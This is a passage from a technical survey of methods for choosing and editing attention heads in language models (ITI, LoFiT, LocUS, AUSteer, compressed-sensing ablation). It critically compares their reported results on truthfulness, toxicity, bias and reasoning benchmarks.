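Tallini and colleagues built LocUS on this score, but used it to choose where to shift a head rather than rescale it. They made the word list by comparing texts that have a property with texts that lack it and keeping the roughly 140 words that best distinguish the two. For a third of the toxicity experiments, they then removed overly general words by hand.

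LocUS keeps every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the model's average, so the user doesn't have to set $K$. In the main experiments, on models with about a thousand heads, it selected between 32 and 49. At each selected head, LocUS adds a difference of means, as ITI does, but first restricts it to a subspace defined by 20 concept words. This is meant to leave out irrelevant differences between the two sets of texts.

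Even the highest-scoring heads write mostly things other than the target concept. For movie-review sentiment in DeepSeek-7B, the highest score was 0.111, meaning the concept words explained 11% of that head's output. The words SOMP selected for this head were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which describe the subject of the reviews rather than their sentiment. The second-ranked head was more relevant, with words such as "terrible", "great" and "wonderful".

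The next table shows the percentage of toxic responses, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. ITI edited the same number of heads as LocUS.

| Model | No edit | ITI | LocUS heads, no subspace | LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.7 (7.2) | 10.2 (8.1) | 0.3 (13.0) | 2.0 (8.2) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 24.1 (10.7) | 33.2 (11.0) | 3.6 (12.8) | 2.6 (13.5) |
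| Llama-8B | 13.2 (9.4) | 14.5 (9.8) | 1.6 (12.1) | 2.0 (14.3) |

Across toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy, LocUS beat ITI in eight of nine comparisons. Tallini and colleagues attribute this to the choice of heads, arguing that probes find heads that detect a property while EVR finds heads that write it. This is plausible, but the methods also compute and scale their edits differently. ITI barely raised perplexity in the toxicity experiments, so its edits may have been weaker. A proper test would apply the same edit to both sets of heads while keeping the disturbance to ordinary text equal.

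Choosing heads accounts for most of LocUS's improvement over steering whole layers. Adding the subspace restriction strengthened the effect in five of nine comparisons and weakened it in four. LocUS failed to reduce sycophancy in Llama-8B, as did nearly every other method tested.

Tallini and colleagues limit the method to properties that change a model's choice of words. Truthfulness is difficult because a true answer can use almost any vocabulary. On TruthfulQA, where true answers contain more negations, an automatic word list could easily select heads that produce denials.

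### Finding important heads with fewer ablation runs

For abilities such as arithmetic, which have no obvious word list, ablation is a natural choice. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for ways to reduce the computation it requires. Testing 1,024 heads one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations of the model, each on about 100 problems. A more careful greedy search removes the most important head, tests all the others again, and repeats. Finding five heads this way takes about 5,120 evaluations.

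Compressed sensing instead switches off many heads at once. It relies on two assumptions, that only a few heads matter much for a given task and that their effects roughly add up. For each evaluation, Bair and colleagues switch off a random 1–5% of the heads and record the accuracy $y$. They then estimate each head's effect $x_j$ by solving

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

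Here $M$ is the number of evaluations, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on, and $\Phi$ is a table of ones and zeros showing which heads were off in each evaluation. The L1 penalty pushes most effects to zero. The heads with the most negative effects are those whose removal lowers accuracy most. The better version, called stratified sampling, turns each head off about equally often.

Bair and colleagues compared the searches on Llama-3.1-8B, which solves 78.5% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems. They switched off the five heads that each search found and measured the change in percentage points.

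| Search | Evaluations | Change on GSM8K | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, retesting after each head | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| One head at a time | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Compressed sensing, random | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Compressed sensing, stratified | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

The −48.4 is a single result. Over three seeds, stratified sampling averaged −40.6, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Across six Llama and Qwen models, the average losses on GSM8K ranged from 23 to 61 points, while general performance fell by no more than 1.3. The five heads for writing code were less consistent, with losses from 7 to 49 points.

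The claimed saving of up to 50 times doesn't include the evaluations needed to tune the method's settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 evaluations with three different fractions of heads switched off. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, which is more than testing every head once. The method saves time when good settings are already known or when the model has many more heads.

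Removing some heads hurts performance on almost every task. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points on math, 63 on code and 38 on general tests. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal heads and filter them out. Without a check on unrelated tasks, ranking heads by ablation score would put such a head first for nearly any skill.

Two of the heads the method found for math match heads identified in earlier work, one attending to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Switching off these two lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 35 points. However, keeping the task heads while removing most of the others left the model performing poorly, so the task heads are necessary but not sufficient.

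### Ranking heads by sensitivity to gender

Using gradients to choose heads avoids repeated ablation. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) does this in ROBIN, a method meant to reduce gender bias. ROBIN uses pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in the gender of their pronouns.

For each sentence, ROBIN computes how strongly the loss on the pronouns depends on a head's attention weights. This is the gradient norm $g_h$. It averages the norm and its square over all $2N$ sentences:

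$$G_h = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i g_h^{(i)}, \qquad C_h = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \bigl(g_h^{(i)}\bigr)^2$$

ROBIN rescales both scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across heads, then adds them. The squared score gives extra weight to heads that react strongly to a few sentences. The choice of score hardly matters, because rankings by $G_h$, $C_h$ and their sum correlated above 0.9 with one another.

At the top heads, ROBIN subtracts the output for one sentence in each pair from the output for the other. It finds the four directions $V_h$ along which these differences are largest and removes them:

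$$z \leftarrow z - V_h^{\top} V_h z$$

Jahan compared this with switching off the 20 heads that had the highest average gradients. The bias gap below is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities the model gives to the two versions of the pronouns. Perplexity is in brackets and is not comparable between the BERT and GPT models.

| Model | No edit | 20 heads off | ROBIN, 20 heads |
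|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 (13.6) | 2.2 (25.2) | 2.5 (14.5) |
| BERT | 46.0 (12.1) | 20.7 (13.4) | 19.1 (12.0) |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 (126.2) | 4.5 (311.9) | 7.0 (135.3) |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 (71.4) | 10.5 (96.3) | 9.8 (75.6) |

Removing a few directions clearly did less damage than switching off whole heads, even though the rankings overlapped heavily. The results give less evidence about whether the ranking found biased heads. ROBIN's score averages over both sentences without comparing them, so a head that helps predict "he" and "she" equally well can still rank high. The selection is also not narrow, since twenty heads are 14% of the heads in BERT and GPT-2 and 28% in the smaller models.

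Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the improvement, and acknowledges that this reuse may overstate the improvement. Scores on StereoSet, a second bias test, changed inconsistently. Jahan also didn't compare the selected heads with randomly chosen ones, so the results are stronger evidence for the edit than for the ranking.

### Backup heads

Ablation can miss an important head because other heads take over when it is removed, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model made up the other 0.3. Direct logit attribution would score the head at 0.5 and ablation at 0.2.

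The best-known case of self-repair, in which other heads compensate for those switched off, is in GPT-2 small, on sentences that end with one of two names. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name. When researchers switch them off, backup heads attend more to that name and copy it instead. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a different kind of compensation by two negative heads, which normally lower the name's score. When the name movers are off, these two heads attend to the name less and so suppress it less. They account for 39% of the self-repair.

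Backup heads are hard to find because removing one has little effect while the name movers still work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a test with eight known backups. Ranking heads by ordinary ablation placed a random backup above a random non-backup head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%. This second method requires identifying the main heads first.

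Compressed sensing is unlikely to find such pairs by chance. If each evaluation switches off a random 2% of heads, the two heads in any particular pair are both switched off about once in 2,500 evaluations. A run of 100 evaluations therefore has only a 4% chance of testing that pair. Bair and colleagues' equation treats such interactions as noise.

### Noisy ranks and overlapping heads

Rankings from small samples are unstable, especially below the first few places. Bair and colleagues compared compressed sensing with testing every head separately on GSM8K. With 100 evaluations, compressed sensing recovered on average half of the top two heads, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. With 300, these shares rose to 67%, 53% and 27%. They explain that only two heads matter much here, so there is little reason to expect the methods to agree on the others.

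A useless head can easily look important by chance. As a rough calculation, suppose switching off such a head changes 10 answers out of 100, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. Measured accuracy then varies by about 3 points. Among 1,024 such heads, the largest measured drop would be about 10 points. A real drop of 28 points, like that for the top math head in Llama-3.1-8B, stands out from this noise, but a real drop of 5 points does not. Quadrupling the number of problems would only halve the noise.

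Even fewer examples can make the results almost meaningless. Bair and colleagues used 6 of their 12 prompts to find heads involved in swearing. In Qwen-2.5-14B, switching off the five heads they found reduced swearing by an average of 33 points, but the standard deviation over three seeds was 30. It is therefore essential to test the chosen heads on new examples. In the study of secure code, the researchers chose each method's settings on the same data they used for the final scores, so those scores reflect what the methods can achieve with ideal tuning.

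The final difficulty is that heads can carry the same information. Two such heads will both have accurate probes, so a top-$K$ list can include both even if editing the second adds nothing. This overlap can have a large effect. Bair and colleagues' greedy search, which retests the remaining heads after each removal, reduced rhyming ability by 59 points, compared with 43 points for removing the top five heads from a single ranking.

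*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes another way to judge heads as a group, combining ablation with patching in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Training handles overlap between heads differently because it adjusts all the heads together. JoLA's penalty counts open gates, so closing the gate on one of two duplicate heads reduces it. LoFiT's L1 penalty is the same whether a change is made in one duplicate or split between both, but an even split halves each head's score and could push both off the list.

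## Why edit heads rather than neurons, layers or the residual stream?

The selection methods described so far are based on the assumption that the head is the right unit to edit. The choice of unit matters less for fixed offsets than for edits that depend on the input, because adding an offset at a head has the same effect as adding a restricted vector to the residual stream. Computed edits also perform about equally well at heads and in the stream.

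### Head offsets as residual-stream vectors

Suppose an edit adds offsets at some of the heads in layer $l$. Multiplying out the sum over heads gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} \bigl(z_t^{(l,i)} + \alpha\, v_l^i\bigr) W_O^{(l,i)} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} z_t^{(l,i)} W_O^{(l,i)} + b_l, \qquad b_l = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_l^i\, W_O^{(l,i)}$$

where $v_l^i$ is zero for every head outside the selection. The vector $b_l$ is the same for every token and every text. However many heads an edit covers in a layer, the rest of the model receives one constant vector, which is why Li and colleagues could store ITI as a bias.

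Take an invented model whose stream has three numbers, with two heads that each output one number. Their output blocks are $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. Offsets of 3 and 2 add

$$3 \times (1, 0, 2) + 2 \times (0, 1, -1) = (3, 2, 4)$$

to the stream. Adding $(3, 2, 4)$ directly, with no head edits, would give exactly the same model. But no pair of offsets can add $(0, 0, 1)$, because every combination has the form $(a,\ b,\ 2a - b)$.

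For fixed offsets, the choice of heads limits which layers receive a vector and which directions it can take. In Llama 2-7B, offsets to one head can span at most 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and offsets to eight heads in the same layer can span at most 1,024. Editing all 32 heads in a layer can add any vector to the stream if the output projection is invertible, which makes it equivalent to ordinary residual-stream steering.

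Editing a single head can change the stream only within that head's subspace, which on average contains just 1/32 of the squared length of a randomly drawn stream direction. LoFiT's 32 offsets contain 4,096 numbers in total, as many as one unrestricted stream vector, but they are spread over several layers, and each offset's 128 numbers are confined to one head's subspace.

Adding a constant offset to a head's output is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream between that layer's attention stage and its MLP. Many steering methods instead add their vector after the layer, so it doesn't affect that layer's MLP. The equivalence fails in Gemma 2, which normalizes the attention output before adding it to the stream, so the offset's contribution varies with the text.

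### Edits that depend on the input

Scaling a head adds $(A_l^i \odot z_t^{(l,i)})\,W_O^{(l,i)}$ to the stream, and this vector changes with the head's output. In the small example, doubling the first head's output adds $(5, 0, 10)$ when that output is 5 and $(-1, 0, -2)$ when it is −1, so adding a constant vector to the stream can't reproduce the edit. An edit computed from the stream generally can't either, because the stream is a sum that doesn't separate out the head's contribution.

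Heads have an advantage for scaling and ablation because their outputs are still separate before they are added to the residual stream. JoLA's scales and attention head reweighting both use this separation. So does Wang and colleagues' IDEEA, in which the direction of the edit depends on the head's current output. LoFiT uses it only to select heads, since its finished edit consists of offsets.

The effect of adding a vector to just one token also depends on the text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) works out how adding a vector $r$ to the hidden state of token $n$ affects each head. The token's key changes by $r W_K$, which alters how much attention the token gets, and its value changes by $r W_V$. A later token $t$ receives $a_{t,n}\, r W_V$, where $a_{t,n}$ is its new attention weight on token $n$. The same vector can therefore have a large effect on one later token and almost none on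 another.

### Whole heads or single coordinates?

Li and colleagues compared ITI's usual edit, which shifts only selected heads, with shifting every head in the model and with shifting individual coordinates, meaning single entries of head outputs. To choose the coordinates, they joined the outputs of all heads into one vector, trained a single probe on it and kept the coordinates with the largest absolute weights, as many as the selected heads contain. The joint probe reached 84.4% accuracy, barely better than the best single-head probe.

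| Edit in LLaMA-7B | Best α | True (%) | Informative (%) | True × Info (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6 | 96.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
| All heads | 5 | 37.1 | 95.4 | 35.4 | 0.08 |
| Selected coordinates | 15 | 55.3 | 70.9 | 39.2 | 1.95 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 45.1 | 93.8 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The coordinate edit produced the most true answers, but 29% of its answers were uninformative. It also changed predictions on ordinary text about seven times as much as the head edit did. As few as 26.2% of its answers may have been both true and informative, compared with at least 28.1% without any edit and 38.9% with selected heads.

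The 3.1-point gap in True × Info between heads and coordinates is small compared with ITI's variation between runs. The difference in KL divergence is stronger evidence for whole heads. A theoretical reason to prefer whole heads is that a rotation can change a head's coordinates without changing the model, but it can't change the subspace the head writes to.

Shifting all heads amounts to adding an unrestricted vector to the residual stream in each of the 32 layers. Li and colleagues take the lower score from shifting all heads as evidence that the edit should be sparse. But this doesn't show that the residual stream is a bad place to edit, because residual-stream steering usually adds a vector in only one or a few layers.

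Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that whole heads are too coarse a unit to edit. They edited one head in layer 27 of Llama 2-7B's chat version and tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unedited model scored 70.5%. Steering the whole head with ITI raised accuracy to 71.6%, while steering only coordinate 84 raised it to 74.5%. Steering some other coordinates lowered accuracy, and adding two harmful ones to a group of four helpful ones made the result worse.

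Feng and colleagues tried 32 of the head's 128 coordinates, so the best one probably came out ahead partly by luck. In their example, coordinate 84 makes the answer "yes" more likely on a question where "yes" is correct. If it does this on every question, it would correct a model's tendency to say "no" too often without improving the model's judgment. Measuring accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct would show whether that is happening.

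Their method, AUSteer, compares matched good and bad answers and counts how often a coordinate is higher for the good one. It keeps at most 100 coordinates with the most consistent differences and scales each one:

$$\hat{x}_i = (1 + \gamma_i)\, x_i$$

AUSteer gives more consistent coordinates a larger $\gamma_i$. Because its scaling depends on the input, AUSteer differs from ITI in the type of edit as well as the site.

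An ablation on Gemma 2 9B helps separate the effect of where an edit is made from the effect of letting it depend on the input. AUSteer, editing coordinates in the MLPs, averaged 83.96%, compared with 81.17% for ITI. Replacing AUSteer's input-dependent scaling with fixed shifts lowered its score to 82.05%. The scaling therefore accounted for about two thirds of its lead over ITI, leaving less than a point for the different site and selection method.

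A small group of coordinates in the residual stream can also be enough to steer a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make models refuse requests or stop refusing them. They could set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, a vector with 9 nonzero entries out of 3,072 lost about 5% of its success rate on one set of harmful prompts. Randomly removing up to about 40% of entries also had little effect, so the refusal signal seems to be spread redundantly over many coordinates.

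### One layer or many?

Yin and colleagues tested layer selection by training a probe on the joined head outputs of each layer. They scored each head by the accuracy of its layer's probe, then trained offsets for the top $K$ heads as usual. This method scored an average of 67.2% across three models and three tasks, compared with 73.4% for heads chosen by LoFiT.

In Llama 2-7B, $K = 32$ is the number of heads in a layer, so the layer method puts every edit in one layer. By the algebra above, this trains a single unrestricted residual-stream vector. The experiment therefore compares one unrestricted vector at one depth with restricted vectors at several depths. It doesn't show whether LoFiT did better because it chose useful heads or because it edited more layers. Randomly drawn heads, which are usually spread over many layers, also did slightly better on average than the layer method.

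Most of the 6.2-point gap comes from TruthfulQA, where the layer method averaged 43.6% and LoFiT averaged 58.4%. The layer method scored only 31.5% there with Llama 2-13B. On CLUTRR and MQuAKE, the average gap was only 1.9 points, and the layer method scored higher on MQuAKE with Gemma-7B. A fairer test would add unrestricted vectors to the layers that contain LoFiT's heads, with the same number of trained values.

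### Heads against the residual stream and MLPs

Feng and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison of editing heads and editing the residual stream by running ITI and contrastive activation addition (CAA) on the same tasks. Both methods add vectors computed from contrasting examples, but ITI adds them to heads and CAA adds them to the stream. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three commonsense tests and two sets of math problems.

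| Model | No edit | ITI (heads) | CAA (stream) | AUSteer (head coordinates) | AUSteer (MLP coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat | 56.0 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

ITI and CAA both average 73.4% across the models, and their results for reducing toxic responses differ by at most 1.1 points on any model. This is good evidence that heads have no general advantage over the residual stream for computed, fixed edits, though a larger difference could still appear on a particular behavior, as in the toxicity results for LocUS. The MLP version of AUSteer beats the head version on two of the three models, which is also evidence against a general advantage for attention heads.

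Lai and colleagues found that trained edits worked better on attention heads than on bias terms, MLP layers or hidden states. Editing several types of component at once often made performance worse. Their explanation is that heads encode important relationships between meanings, while the other components mostly refine intermediate representations. Overfitting may also explain why combined edits did worse, since editing more components usually means training more parameters on the same small dataset.

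Editing heads doesn't guarantee a good result. In Lai and colleagues' main experiments, ReFT, which edits hidden states, beat LoFiT, which edits heads, on every average they report for both Llama and Qwen. On commonsense reasoning with Llama-3.1-8B, ReFT scored 66.0% and LoFiT scored 56.2%. JoLA, which also edits heads, beat both. The form of the edit and how it is trained can evidently matter as much as where it is made.

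Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, argue for editing the residual stream after the whole layer. They criticize JoLA for letting training choose the site without explaining why some sites work better. Their own explanation starts with the MLP in most current models, which computes

$$\operatorname{MLP}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. They compare a small change to the weights with a small change to the input $h$. To first order, both affect the output through $W_g$ and $W_u$ in similar ways, but changing the weights also adds $(\Delta W_d)\,m$. An edit before the MLP can't account for that term, while an edit after it can.

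Editing only the MLP's output misses changes that reach the residual stream through attention. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP output had 40–70% of the magnitude of the full layer output, depending on the layer. They therefore edit the stream after the layer has added both the attention and MLP outputs to it. On average, their method came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters.

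This argument holds only if the edit depends on the activation. Adding a constant vector to the MLP's output is identical to adding it to the stream after the layer, because the layer adds the MLP's output to the stream. Adila and colleagues' distinction therefore does not apply to fixed offsets like those of ITI and LoFiT.

Their analysis also shows a weakness of stream edits. Once a layer has added its contribution to the stream, an edit can't change the old stream and the new contribution separately unless they occupy different directions. Adila and colleagues found that training weight updates together with stream edits could beat either alone by up to 3.8%, which they attribute partly to separating the two contributions. Scaling a head avoids this problem for that head because it acts before the addition.

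*MetaSteer* (2026) describes the residual stream as the most common place to intervene, since it is easy to access throughout the model and suits simple vector addition. However, a change there can affect many later computations at once. Head offsets have the same drawback because they also enter the stream. They can be more specific only through the directions and layers they use.

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model writing software tests tolerated stronger edits just before the attention output projection than at the MLP's output. MLP edits could still improve correctness at moderate strengths. The paper suggests that later layers can compensate better for the attention edit. However, the output projection may shrink that edit, so the same nominal strength may not change the residual stream equally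 at both sites. A better test would match the two edits by their effect on ordinary text.

### What a head writes and where it attends

All of these methods change what a component writes. We can instead change a head's attention weights so that it gathers information from different tokens. New weights can only produce a different weighted average of the value vectors already present. If two tokens have values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, moving attention from an even split to 90% on the first changes the output from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.9, 0.1)$. No set of attention weights can produce $(3, 3)$, but adding an offset to the output can. However, an offset can't make the head attend to a token it has ignored.

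Steering the residual stream can do both. Suppose someone adds the same vector $s$ to the stream at every token before an attention stage. Leaving out normalization, a head's new output is

$$\sum_{j \le t} a'_{t,j}\,(v_j + s W_V) = \sum_{j \le t} a'_{t,j}\, v_j + s W_V$$

because the weights sum to one. Here $a'_{t,j}$ are the attention weights after steering. The stream vector therefore becomes a fixed offset $s W_V$ at every head in that layer, along with whatever change it causes in the attention weights.

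*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this near the end of two models, using vectors trained to improve reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 38.8% whether the vector was trained directly after the attention stage or before it, and the vector apparently worked by bypassing the attention pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper does not rule out that several heads contribute together.

Cheng and colleagues measured the two effects in the middle layers, where steering usually works best. They used refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and tested whether the models would refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. To remove the effect on attention patterns, at each step they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights and made the steered model use them. They did the same with the value vectors. The table shows the average drop in steering success,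 in percentage points.

| What Cheng and colleagues removed from steering | Loss |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.8 |
| All changes to value vectors | 64.0 |
| Only the steering vector's direct effect on values | 47.0 |
| Only its direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 |

Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing the information heads move between tokens, and hardly by changing which tokens they attend to. This may be partly because adding the same vector to every token shifts all the keys equally, and adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the softmax output. In real models, position encoding and normalization keep the cancellation from being exact. The large loss from removing the direct effect on MLPs also shows that attention isn't the whole explanation.

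The result supports editing head outputs for behavior like refusal, but Cheng and colleagues tested only one concept. Also, once a prompt has triggered a refusal, the model needs little more information from it. Tasks that require finding a particular fact in a long text could depend much more on attention weights.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports more mixed results on a task that depends on the input. Its prompts contain different numbers of the symbols B and C, and the researchers measured how the counts changed Pythia-410M's preference between two answers. They then transferred either the attention weights or the values of selected heads from one prompt to another. A score of 1 means the transfer fully reproduced the effect of changing the counts.

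For three arrangements of the symbols, transferring values scored 0.88, 0.92 and 0.85, while transferring attention weights scored 0.35, 0.12 and 0.18. When all the C symbols came first, transferring attention weights scored 0.72 and transferring values scored 0.61. The order of the symbols can therefore determine whether the same task depends mainly on values or about equally on values and attention weights.

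Changing attention weights makes most sense when someone knows which tokens matter. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) tested this on obfuscated programs, whose names and structure make them hard to read. Obfuscation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting program behavior from 76.5% to 64.0% on one benchmark. The paper's method, CodeSteer, finds the statements that can affect a program's output, then shifts the model's attention toward their tokens while the model writes its answer. This often restored accuracy to about the level for ordinary code. A fixed offset can't encode this guidance, because the relevant statements are in different places in every program.

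## Do selected heads work better than random ones?

Selected heads work clearly better than random ones when a method computes its edit from recorded activations, as ITI does. When a method learns its edit through training, the advantage is much smaller and sometimes disappears. Two studies draw opposite conclusions about trained edits, although their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Yin and colleagues conclude that choosing the right heads matters for LoFiT, while Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, report that edits at random heads are often just as effective.

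### Training LoFiT's offsets at random heads

Yin and colleagues trained offsets at about 3% of each model's heads (16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B) and varied only how they chose the heads. The table gives accuracy in percent, using MC1 for TruthfulQA and exact matches for the other two tasks. "Longest offsets" and "largest scales" were measured in preliminary training runs over all heads, and the last column is LoFiT's own method.

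| Model and task | No edit | Random heads | Longest offsets | Best probes (ITI) | Largest scales (LoFiT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 23.3 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 60.2 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 46.6 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 18.9 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
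| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 29.1 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 25.4 | 67.1 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.5 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

On average, the heads LoFiT selects give 4 points higher accuracy than random ones. But offsets at random heads already raise accuracy from 38.5% to 69.4%, which is 89% of LoFiT's total gain. On TruthfulQA, offsets at random heads also score far higher than ITI's computed edit, which reached only 33.4% on Llama 2-7B with carefully chosen heads.

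The benefit of selection depends heavily on the task. Averaged over the three models, LoFiT's heads score 6.4 points higher than random ones on TruthfulQA and 4.9 higher on MQuAKE, but only 0.5 higher on CLUTRR. With Llama 2-13B, random heads do better on CLUTRR (90.7% against 89.7%). The heads ITI's probes select score 1.2 to 3.1 points lower than random heads on CLUTRR in all three models.

More than half of LoFiT's total advantage over random heads comes from two of the nine comparisons. It leads by 11.5 points on TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B and by 9.1 points on MQuAKE with Llama 2-13B. The other seven gaps average 2.1 points. CLUTRR has 450 test questions and accuracy on it is near 90%, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points, and the gaps on that task could easily be due to chance.

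LoFiT's heads still outperform random heads in eight of the nine comparisons. If selected and random heads were equally good and the comparisons were independent, LoFiT's heads would come out ahead in at least eight about 2% of the time. Heads selected by ITI's probes come out ahead in six of nine, and under the same assumptions they would do so in at least six about 25% of the time. The evidence that selection helps is therefore reasonable for LoFiT's scales and weak for ITI's probes.

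These calculations treat each random-head score as typical of random heads, which may not be true. Yin and colleagues don't report error bars, how many random sets they drew, or how many seeds they used for this comparison. LoFiT's scores are identical to those in their main results, which average two seeds, but the random scores may come from a single set of heads per model. With Llama 2-13B on TruthfulQA, the heads with the longest offsets scored 14 points below the random ones, which suggests how much the choice of set can matter. Without that result, choosing by offset length would beat random selection by 2.3 points on average instead of 0.5.

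LoFiT's advantage might also come from which layers its heads are in. Its heads tend to cluster in neighboring layers, whereas Yin and colleagues sampled the random heads uniformly from the whole model. Comparing LoFiT's heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether the choice of heads matters beyond the choice of layers. In a footnote, the paper reports that sampling more heads from the layers that seemed important worked worse than uniform sampling, which is some evidence against the layer explanation. Taking the same number of heads from every layer also worked worse, but the paper gives no scores for either method.

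### Repeating ITI with random heads

Li and colleagues had reported large gains from ITI on Alpaca-7B, the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. Wang and Veitch repeated ITI on this model. They chose the 16 heads, out of 1,024, with the most accurate probes and computed the usual difference-of-means offsets. Then they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed offsets the same way, and tried a range of intervention strengths for each set.

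The selected heads had much higher True × Info scores than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness at any strength. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that the selected heads affect truthfulness more than random ones do.

Wang and Veitch suggest that random heads may do worse because they get worse edits. ITI uses the same recorded activations to choose heads and to compute directions, so a head with an inaccurate probe probably also gets a poor direction. Comparing random heads with selected ones therefore doesn't separate the effect of the head from the effect of the direction.

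A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Their training set has about 1,570 true answers and 2,010 false ones. Suppose each of a head's 128 output entries varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Even if the head carries no information about truth, sampling noise gives the difference between the two class means a typical length of

$$\sqrt{128\left(\frac{1}{1570}+\frac{1}{2010}\right)} \approx 0.38$$

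With a real difference of that length, a probe could reach only about 58% accuracy, so the computed direction is mostly noise for heads below that level. ITI rescales every direction to length 1 before applying it, so it pushes these heads as hard as the others. Li and colleagues had already found that pushing selected heads in random directions barely changes the model.

### Finding the best edit at a given set of heads

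Wang and Veitch argue that a fair comparison of sets of heads should use the best edit each set allows. They look for that edit by training a form of LoRA that can be confined to particular heads.

In each layer, let $o_t$ be the outputs of all 32 heads at token $t$, joined end to end into 4,096 numbers, and let $W_O$ be the layer's full output projection. The simplest version of LoRA, with rank 1, adds the product of a column and a row of trained numbers to $W_O$. The attention stage then adds

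$$o_t W_O + (a \cdot o_t)\, c$$

to the residual stream. Here $a$ and $c$ are trained vectors with 4,096 entries each. The vector $c$ works like a steering vector, and the number $a \cdot o_t$ sets its strength, which varies from token to token.

In this form, the edit doesn't belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore write $c$ as $b W_O$, which lets them split it into one piece per head:

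$$(a \cdot o_t) \sum_{i=1}^{32} b_i\, W_O^{(i)}$$

This is the same as changing each head's output by

$$z_t^{(i)} \leftarrow z_t^{(i)} + (a \cdot o_t)\, b_i$$

with 128 numbers in each $b_i$. Setting $b_i$ to zero for every head outside the chosen set confines the edit to the heads inside it. If $a \cdot o_t$ were a constant, this would be a LoFiT offset.

The training data are 6,560 pairs of true and false answers from 60% of TruthfulQA's questions. The loss, called IPO, is a relative of the DPO loss that LoFiT uses:

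$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

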